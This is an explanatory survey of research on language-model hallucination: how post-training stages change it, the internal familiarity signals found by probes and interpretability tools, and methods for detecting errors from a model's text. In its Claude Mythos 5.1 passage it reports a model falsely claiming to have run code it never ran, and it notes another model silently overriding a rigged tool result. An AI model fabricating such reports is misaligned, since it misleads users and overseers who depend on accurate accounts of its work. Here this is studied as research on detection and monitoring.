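A few developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the fully open OLMo 2 models follow the same recipe. Agreement between the two families is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently designed ones.

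Huang and colleagues measured confident answers at each stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Tülu 3 stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

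Confident errors increased at every stage, but so did confident right answers. The number of confident errors rose 14-fold, while the share of confident answers that were wrong only roughly tripled. The 95% threshold also applies to the average probability per token, so a three-token answer can pass with an overall probability of 0.95³, or about 86%. A calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of such answers.

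Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO made Tülu 3 better at abstaining in most situations, while RLVR made it worse. But on questions with missing information, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the training data contained too few examples of such questions.

The results for the later training stages are more favorable in OLMo 3. Becker and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage for the same 500 biographies as in their training experiment, and again measured the unsupported claims.

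| OLMo 3 stage | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% |
| RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% |

DPO accounted for most of the improvement. After DPO, the model refused far more often but still produced more supported claims in total. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the share of supported claims barely changed, going from 77.9% to 76.6% and then to 78.5%. The later stages therefore helped mainly with obscure people, about whom the model had been inventing details.

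RLVR reduced abstention in Tülu 3 and slightly increased it in OLMo 3. However, the tests differed, with one requiring the model to recognize a missing number in a math problem and the other an unfamiliar name. The models' earlier training also differed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the first stage of OLMo 3 Instruct starts from a model already fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples. Its supervised fine-tuning then adds text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so some of its behavior may come from closed models.

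Errors about supplied text followed a different pattern in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which tested whether the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 could recall information from its prompt. The model failed on 194 of 400 attempts before post-training, 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Nearly all the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning. A related OLMo 3 model, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on code, got worse at recall, with accuracy on one version of the task falling from 59% to 51%.

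Some weaknesses hardly change at any stage. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well OLMo 3 distinguished sound sources from flawed ones, with a score of zero meaning that the model made no distinction. Its score for spotting incoherent methods rose from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning, but its score for spotting fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

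### Training closed models through an interface

Outsiders can run a limited version of these experiments on closed models when developers offer fine-tuning as a service. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's services to try to teach new facts to five models, all since superseded. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo memorized every answer in a set of questions about recent news. The two Gemini 1.5 models learned at most 6% of the answers, possibly because Google's service changed the models too little.

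Wu and colleagues then changed the year in the questions to a future year, so the correct response was to decline to answer. One original question was about the temperature at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on a day in September 2024, which was 103 degrees. A fine-tuned model gave the same answer for the same day in 2030. The three OpenAI models responded correctly to only 4% to 10% of the altered questions.

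These errors resemble the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found, in which a new fact displaces the right response to a similar question. But the published results do not include the models' scores on the altered questions before fine-tuning, so they do not show how much worse the models became. The study also did not test whether the models lost old facts unrelated to the new ones, the effect found in PaLM 2-S.

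A closer test would fine-tune two copies of a closed model, one only on facts it already knows and one on a mix of known and unknown facts, then ask both about other facts the original model knew. OpenAI's existing fine-tuning customers can still run this test, but they can't reproduce the remedies that involve freezing layers or changing the training objective, because the service allows neither.

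### How far the effects carry over

The main reason to expect similar effects in open and closed models is that their developers use the same broad training methods. The results on new facts support this expectation well, since learning new facts made a closed Google model and open models from two other companies worse at recalling facts they already knew. Calibration also worsened after post-training in GPT-4 and in all five open models that Huang and colleagues tested.

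The flagship closed models are probably much larger than most of the models in these experiments, so the findings may not apply to them. So far, though, the problems have persisted in larger models. Abstention hardly changed between the 8- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, and confident errors were at least as common in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 as in the 8-billion-parameter one. Neither comparison includes a model as large as today's largest or tests whether a larger model loses fewer old facts when it learns new ones.

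Secret training data are a more serious obstacle. The experiments on new facts show what happens if a developer trains a model until it has learned many facts it didn't know, which a developer can choose not to do. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its open-weight Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. Developers of closed models may do the same, but outsiders can't check, so they can't tell how much of a closed model's error rate comes from fine-tuning on new facts.

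Training aimed at honesty can reverse a training stage's effect on hallucination. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than an earlier reasoning model on questions about people, as the open-model studies of 2025 would suggest. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on SimpleQA far more often than its predecessor o4-mini. Shi and colleagues produced a similar reversal in open models by changing a tenth of the training problems and rewarding abstention on them. The effect of reinforcement learning on hallucination therefore depends heavily on which behavior is rewarded, so an open model can be a misleading guide to a closed one trained with a different reward.

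## Studies of what happens inside the models

Training experiments measure how post-training changes a model's answers. To study what changes inside the model, researchers read its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at every layer for each token (piece of text) it processes. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, but Anthropic has published studies of activations in its own closed models, which makes a limited comparison between open and closed models possible.

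### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model's output from its activations, such as whether an answer is false. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. They ask the model many questions with known answers and label each reply right or wrong.
2. They record the activation at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
3. They fit one weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.
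4. They test the probe on questions that it did not see in step 3.

The most common kind, a linear probe, turns the weighted sum into a probability:

risk of error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *x*'s are the numbers in the activation, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2 and a constant of −0.4. The sum *s* would be 1.8 and the risk of error would be 86%. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes very little computation compared with running the model.

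A probe that does well in step 4 shows that the activations carry information about errors, but not that the model uses this information. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. The probe may also have learned a shortcut. If most of the wrong answers in its training set were about athletes and most of the right ones were about capital cities, it could score well by distinguishing sport from geography. Testing the probe on a different kind of question can expose the shortcut.

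### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, which newer models have replaced. They asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

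Instead of training a probe, the team used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break each activation down into a few parts from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + constant

Each *d* is a direction, a fixed list of numbers, and each *a* measures how active that direction is. Nearly all the *a*'s are zero for any one token. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a "feature". The autoencoder learns these features without labels, so it isn't trained specifically to detect familiar names.

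The team then looked for features that were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse. They scored each feature for known names by taking the share of known names that activated it and subtracting the share of unknown names that did. For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. To find features that worked for every kind of name, they took each feature's lowest score across players, movies, cities and songs, and chose the feature for which this was highest. The table gives examples of names that activated the two chosen features in the smaller model.

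| Known-name feature | Unknown-name feature |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

The best features were in the middle layers. The team also checked the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were more active on these titles, and the known-name features were less active.

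To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller model decline almost every question, and it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When the team instead changed the weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction, the model declined far less often.

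The known-name direction had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one case, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer after the researchers added the known-name direction, as the theory predicts.

The added direction was about twice as large as the activation. Adding such a large direction may show that a feature can control refusal, but it is weaker evidence of how much the feature does so in ordinary use. Removing the unknown-name direction is better evidence of that, because the model normally produces this signal on its own and declined less often without it.

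The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. When Gemma 2 answers a question about a familiar name, some attention heads retrieve facts from the name's position. The feature reduced these heads' attention to the name.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before any post-training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces the signal and post-training teaches the model to decline in response to it. Google had included training examples that encouraged Gemma 2 to decline questions it could not answer. Closed models all go through pretraining, so it is safer to assume that they have the signal than that they decline in response to it. Whether a given model declines depends on post-training that outsiders can't see.

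Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but the effects were weaker than in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Their strength in a much larger closed frontier model is unknown.

### Invented names in long answers

Ferrando and Obeso also helped develop probes that detect invented names while the model is still writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labeled the people, places, products and other entities in long answers as supported or hallucinated, and trained probes to score every token. They applied the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

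On long answers to general and medical questions, the linear probes did far better than methods based on the model's uncertainty. A second kind of probe, trained together with a small set of extra weights inside the model, did better still. Labeling was difficult because it isn't always clear what counts as an entity. For example, a phone model such as the "BlackBerry Curve 8330" is a borderline case.

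The probes also worked on some tasks they had not been trained on, detecting wrong answers to short trivia questions and competition math problems. The answer to a math problem is rarely a name that the model could recognize, so the probes must respond to something broader than familiarity, perhaps a general signal of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues had also found features that seemed to represent uncertainty and predicted wrong answers.

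The math result is encouraging, but probes generalized poorly in the studies that Yona and colleagues cite, so a probe still needs to be tested on the kind of question it will handle.

### Moving a probe to another model

Researchers can't simply copy a probe from one model to another, because its weights refer to positions in the first model's activations. Another model's activations may have a different length and arrange the information differently. The probing method is much easier to transfer, and Gorbett and colleagues used it on all 15 of their open-weight models.

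Obeso and colleagues found that they could use labeled answers from one model to train effective probes on others. The second model reads the first model's answer, and the probe learns from the second model's activations, so researchers don't have to label new answers for every model.

An outsider could check a closed model the same way, by giving its answers to an open-weight surrogate and applying a probe to the surrogate's activations. But the probe's results would then depend on what the surrogate learned in training. If the closed model correctly names an obscure chemist who was absent from the surrogate's training data, the probe may flag the true answer as false. It may also miss a false claim that both models learned from the web. Such misses are probably common, since open and closed models share many errors.

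The surrogate also can't show whether the closed model had any internal sign that its answer was false. Any such sign existed only in the closed model's activations when it wrote the answer, and may have left no trace in the text.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small closed model that Anthropic has since replaced. The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer, and then changed some features to check the estimates.

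They found that the model declined to answer by default. When a user asked a question, features associated with being unable to answer became active unless features that signaled a familiar name or a known answer suppressed them.

For example, the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. His name activated the familiar-name features, which suppressed the default refusal, and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize, the features did not activate and the model declined to answer. The researchers then artificially activated those features for Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess.

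The same circuit can misfire without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model apparently could not recall any of his papers and produced a plausible title from his field instead.

A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about it, and the circuit partly uses recognition as a substitute for that knowledge. The Gemma experiments have the same problem, because they counted a player as known once the model got two facts about him right, even though it could still get many others wrong.

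Tracing a circuit on a few prompts doesn't establish what share of Claude's hallucinations the circuit causes, or that later Claude models work the same way. At least one other finding from the 2025 study has held up, however. In that study, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme for the second line of a couplet before it began writing that line. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found signs of the same planning in the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the activations to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked only about half the time. A comparable test of the refusal circuit would be far more useful for understanding hallucination.

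### Fabrication awareness in Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's more recent studies use natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, because, as Anthropic explains, nobody can check directly whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy as

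1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a Claude-based investigator that used this tool to look for mismatches between the model's activations and its text. Claude sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed the groups. In one group, which Anthropic labeled "fabrication awareness", the model made something up and the descriptions of its activations indicated that it had internally registered doing so.

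The published example is a coding session in which the model had no way to run code. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. In its testing notes, it then claimed that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The descriptions of its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

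In the Karpathy error, the familiarity signal was misleadingly strong, so the model had little internal sign that its answer was wrong. In the coding session, however, that sign seems to have been present, but the model made the false claim anyway. More knowledge would not have helped there, but a monitor that reads activations could have flagged the claim.

The example can't show how often the model hallucinates, because Anthropic selected transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. All the activations also came from an early version of the model. In a separate audit based only on behavior, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. The problem could therefore be rarer in the released model than the example suggests.

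The translation tool also hallucinates. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it activations from a text about Korean historical records, it produced a false claim that the text mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Its translations often get the theme right and the details wrong. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved during training. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, which supports the coding example, where several phrases point to the same conclusion.

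However, those accuracy checks cover only claims about the text that the model was reading. Claims about what the model internally registered can't be checked this way, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. The copy that writes the descriptions is itself a capable language model, so given an activation that encodes only "no code tools" and "test results", it might infer that a report was fabricated. The description would then be accurate, but the copy would have recognized the fabrication, not the model being studied.

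One way to test for this is to measure how often the tool reports a property in transcripts where it should be absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a different property, whether Claude Opus 4.6 internally registered that it was being tested. The tool flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. The card's account of fabrication awareness doesn't include how often the tool flagged honest reports of test results.

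Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translated activations suggested that it had calculated the answer before calling the tool, and a second method, an attribution graph, confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.

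Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitors that run on its deployed models, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The work is urgent partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

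*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind in 2025. If both teams now put less effort into mapping complete mechanisms, detailed studies like the one of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders can't carry out, may remain rare.

### How far Gemma and Claude agree

The studies of Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both found an internal signal that depends on whether a name is familiar, and changing that signal can turn a refusal into an invented answer. The studies were done by different teams, and with Llama 3.1 the evidence covers models from three companies. This is fairly good evidence that training tends to produce such a signal.

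The findings are not fully independent, though. Both teams searched for the causes of behavior among features learned by similar methods, so a bias in those methods could affect both findings. The Gemma study also came out four months before the Claude study.

The circuits in Claude and Gemma also differ. In Claude, refusal is active by default, and familiar names suppress it. In Gemma, activating the known-name feature barely reduced refusals, while removing the unknown-name feature reduced them sharply. Part of this difference may come from how Ferrando and colleagues searched for features in Gemma. They looked only at the last token of each name and excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text, so they could easily have missed a default refusal that becomes active elsewhere in the prompt. The two models may therefore share the whole circuit, or only the part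 that signals whether a name is familiar.

Even a shared circuit would explain only some hallucinations. It cannot easily explain why a model answers the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, since the name is equally familiar both times. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by asking ten open-weight models about 100 recurring events in 2020 and 2022, repeating each question 150 times. They analyzed the questions that a model had answered correctly more than once. The models also gave wrong answers to these questions, which Ricco and colleagues attribute to unstable retrieval of learned facts. These were base models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a post-trained flagship model.

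Later training could also weaken the link between the signal and the refusal. Some open-weight reasoning models answered unsolvable problems even though their internal states indicated that the problems were unsolvable. A heavily trained closed model could similarly have a signal that reliably identifies unfamiliar names and still guess. Researchers could test this on the published training stages of OLMo 3 by looking for the known-name and unknown-name features at each stage and measuring how strongly each feature affects refusals.

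For closed models from OpenAI and Google, outsiders have only indirect evidence. If familiarity suppresses refusal, a model should invent more answers about obscure real things, whose names it has seen a few times, than about things that do not exist. Fan and colleagues found this pattern in their short questions. The pattern is consistent with the circuit found in Claude, but other mechanisms could also produce it. For example, a model could learn in post-training to recognize the kind of made-up title that testers use.

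Familiarity with a name also can't be the only influence on refusal, because adding one line to the prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA, even though the questions contained the same names. Any circuit that explains its refusals must also respond to instructions. Neither the Gemma experiments nor the Jordan and Karpathy examples varied the instructions.

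## Detecting errors from a model's text alone

Outsiders who can't read a closed model's activations can look for errors in its text. They can repeat a question, ask the model how sure it is, use an open-weight model to estimate its uncertainty, or compare its answer with those of other models. Researchers can also run these methods on open-weight models and measure how much better a detector does with access to the internals.

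### Repeating the question

A model should give the same answer every time if it has learned a fact, and varying answers if it is guessing. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) built a detector on this idea. They had GPT-3, a closed model that OpenAI has since replaced, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human labelers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences.

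For each passage, the team sampled 20 more from the same prompt. A language model then compared each original sentence with each new passage, scoring 0 if the passage supported the sentence and 1 if it did not. The sentence's risk score was the average of these 20 scores. A sentence that only four of the 20 passages supported would score 0.8.

The SelfCheckGPT paper measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random detector would score 73% at finding false sentences on this measure, because 73% of the sentences were false. SelfCheckGPT scored 93%, while detectors that used GPT-3's token probabilities scored 81% to 88%. But the test was favorable, because GPT-3 made up some passages entirely. A single wrong date in a long, otherwise accurate answer is probably harder to catch.

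Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much the meaning of the answers varies. "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning, so a detector that compares wording would see uncertainty where there is none. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
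2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*, and the sum runs over all meanings. The full method estimates *P*(*c*) from token probabilities. A text-only version uses the share of answers in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

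Suppose someone asks for a birthday ten times, and the model answers March 3 six times, May 9 three times and June 30 once. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical ones would give 0.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions and six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all since superseded. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

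They also tried the text-only version on GPT-4, which wrote biographies of 21 people with little written about them online. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. This is encouraging for closed models, but the sample is small and GPT-4 is old.

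The grouping step can separate answers that agree. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to October 1, 1998. The method put them in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that a small sample may also miss a plausible meaning. A meaning that the model produces 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten answers.

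### Errors that never vary

A more serious weakness is that ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, the same as ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to detect only arbitrary errors, not misconceptions that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors and errors that vary between samples. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On four open-weight models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers also vary, which makes self-consistent errors look more certain than the average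 right answer.

As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of errors that models repeated consistently stayed about the same or rose slightly. If the trend continues in closed flagship models, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

Post-training can also reduce variation in a model's answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that on 40% of 790 questions about common misconceptions, ten samples from a post-trained model all meant the same thing. Sampling methods give every answer in that group the same score, so their AUROC there is exactly 0.5. Token probabilities still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.603. In one family of models followed through training, the share of such questions rose from 0% before post-training to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO.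 In Tülu 3 it reached only 0.5%, so preference training doesn't always make answers much more uniform.

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) provides direct evidence that closed models repeat themselves. It studied agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Two closed models, whose names the study withholds, made the identical call in 94% to 96% of repeated attempts. Agreement among five samples predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. Tool calls have a fixed format that leaves less room for variation than prose, so factual answers from the same models may vary more. But closed models also failed some easy prompts on every attempt in Kelly and colleagues' exam.

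### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking for a confidence score costs almost nothing and works on any model. In the test by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, each prompt asked for one of four options and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. The team scored each reply with the Brier score:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence averages 0.1875.

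The 200 private questions cover physical reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score among 15 closed models, at 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing with honest probabilities, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367.

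The Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibrated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was better, so its confidence varied with whether it was right. Some of that variation could come from recognizing the type of question, since a model can be confident about arithmetic and unsure about questions on kiosks without being able to tell which of its calculations are wrong.

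Calibration also varies by task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six closed models 102 questions about images of charts and tables. The gap in the last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% | −5.4 |
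| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | −6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on the multiple-choice test, was the only clearly overconfident one here. Newer models have replaced several of those in the table, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

Sánchez also set 41 harder questions that required searching financial documents. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% when the models had only the relevant documents, and from 68% to 81% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Such a score is useless for finding errors, even if its average is about right. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol got about 97% of the chart questions right, so it would have been almost perfectly calibrated if it had stated 97% confidence every time, but that number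 wouldn't have shown which answers were wrong.

Models' stated confidence seems to be getting closer to their accuracy. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when closed models graded other models' answers, newer models' verdicts fit their stated confidence better than older models' did. That test measures consistency, so a model can do well on it even if its verdicts are wrong.

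*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) measured how well GPT-4's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and found an average AUROC of 0.650 across 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. One reason it wasn't higher was that GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, and equal scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Trying 24 different prompts made little difference.

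A much newer model did somewhat better on a much harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling open mathematical conjectures, and then to try 87 of them. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714 for predicting which ones it would settle. The model chose only conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. This left out the easiest cases to rank, so its estimates might do better on an unselected set. The model could also fail to settle a conjecture without saying anything false about it.

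Models seem to lose information when they put their uncertainty into words. Zhao and colleagues asked one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether tool calls were correct. They compared the probability of the token "yes" with a score from 0 to 100 that the model gave when asked. The token probability had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six datasets. A closed model may therefore have a better internal estimate than the one it states, but outsiders can use it only if the API returns token probabilities.

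### Estimating uncertainty with a surrogate

When a closed model's token probabilities are hidden, an outsider can use those of an open-weight surrogate. Shrivastava and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 and to Llama 2 70B. They used the probability that Llama gave to its own answer as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer.

The score is the average accuracy of a system that first answers only its most confident questions and gradually adds the rest. With random confidence scores, GPT-4's score would equal its plain accuracy, 73.5%. Using GPT-4's own stated confidence raised the score to 80.5%, and using Llama's probabilities raised it to 82.1%. Claude v1.3's score was 65.5% with random confidence, 73.5% with its own stated confidence and 76.3% with Llama's probabilities.

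Most of the benefit was therefore available without a surrogate. Mixing the two scores raised GPT-4's result to 83.4%, and adding repeated sampling raised it to 84.6%. Even a weight of 0.001 on the surrogate's score helped, because it broke ties among the questions on which GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9.

Llama's confidence in one answer can predict whether another model's different answer is wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If few documents mention a fact, for example, both models will have had little chance to learn it. Llama's probability therefore serves as a measure of how difficult the question is. Even the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which got only 47% of the questions right, predicted errors about as well as GPT-4's own stated confidence.

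Using a surrogate model's uncertainty to find a closed model's errors stops working well when the closed model has learned many more facts than the surrogate. Suppose a closed model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the surrogate has low confidence on 40, including eight of those 10. The closed model is then wrong on 20% of the low-confidence questions and about 3% of the rest, so the surrogate helps a reviewer find errors. If a newer closed model gets only two questions wrong and the surrogate stays the same, a reviewer who checks the answers to those 40 questions will find at most two errors.

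A surrogate can also fail in the opposite direction, by being confident about an error that it shares with the closed model.

A surrogate model's probabilities can be a poor guide to errors in another model's free text. Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA 30B to estimate the probability of each word in GPT-3's passages. These estimates correlated with human ratings of the passages at −0.23 to 0.36, depending on the formula, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for GPT-3's own probabilities. Some other surrogates did little better than chance at finding false sentences. Manakul and colleagues think this is because models phrase things differently, so a surrogate can assign a low probability to a word that is ordinary in GPT-3's style. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the surrogate scores only the options.

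Zhao and colleagues, who work at Amazon, adapted the idea to agents. Their surrogate reads the user's request, the description of the tools and the call that the agent proposes, but writes no answer of its own. One score is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct. Another compares how likely each value in the call is with and without the request:

score = ln *P*(value, given the request) − ln *P*(value, with the request withheld)

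Suppose an agent books a flight to Lisbon. If the surrogate gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.6 after reading the request and 0.01 without it, the score is 4.1, so the request strongly supports the value. A default setting such as "economy" might have a probability of 0.9 with the request and 0.8 without it, for a score of only 0.12. Probability alone would rate "economy" above "Lisbon", even though the request provides much stronger evidence for "Lisbon".

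The study's best-known result comes from hard programming tasks, where the surrogate's verdict predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. This result covers only 139 tasks and one closed model, and the surrogate was a large open-weight model, not the small one the study recommends for routine use. Across five other datasets with 2,439 items, the small surrogate beat stated confidence by an average of only 0.022.

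The advantage was larger when the surrogate scored individual values in tool calls, with gains of 0.07 to 0.28 over stated confidence, but those gains came from three open-weight agents. The surrogate also beat repeated sampling by 0.14 and 0.19 on the two closed models, which rarely varied their calls. It failed on a customer-service benchmark because most failures there were steps the agent left out, so there was no wrong call to score.

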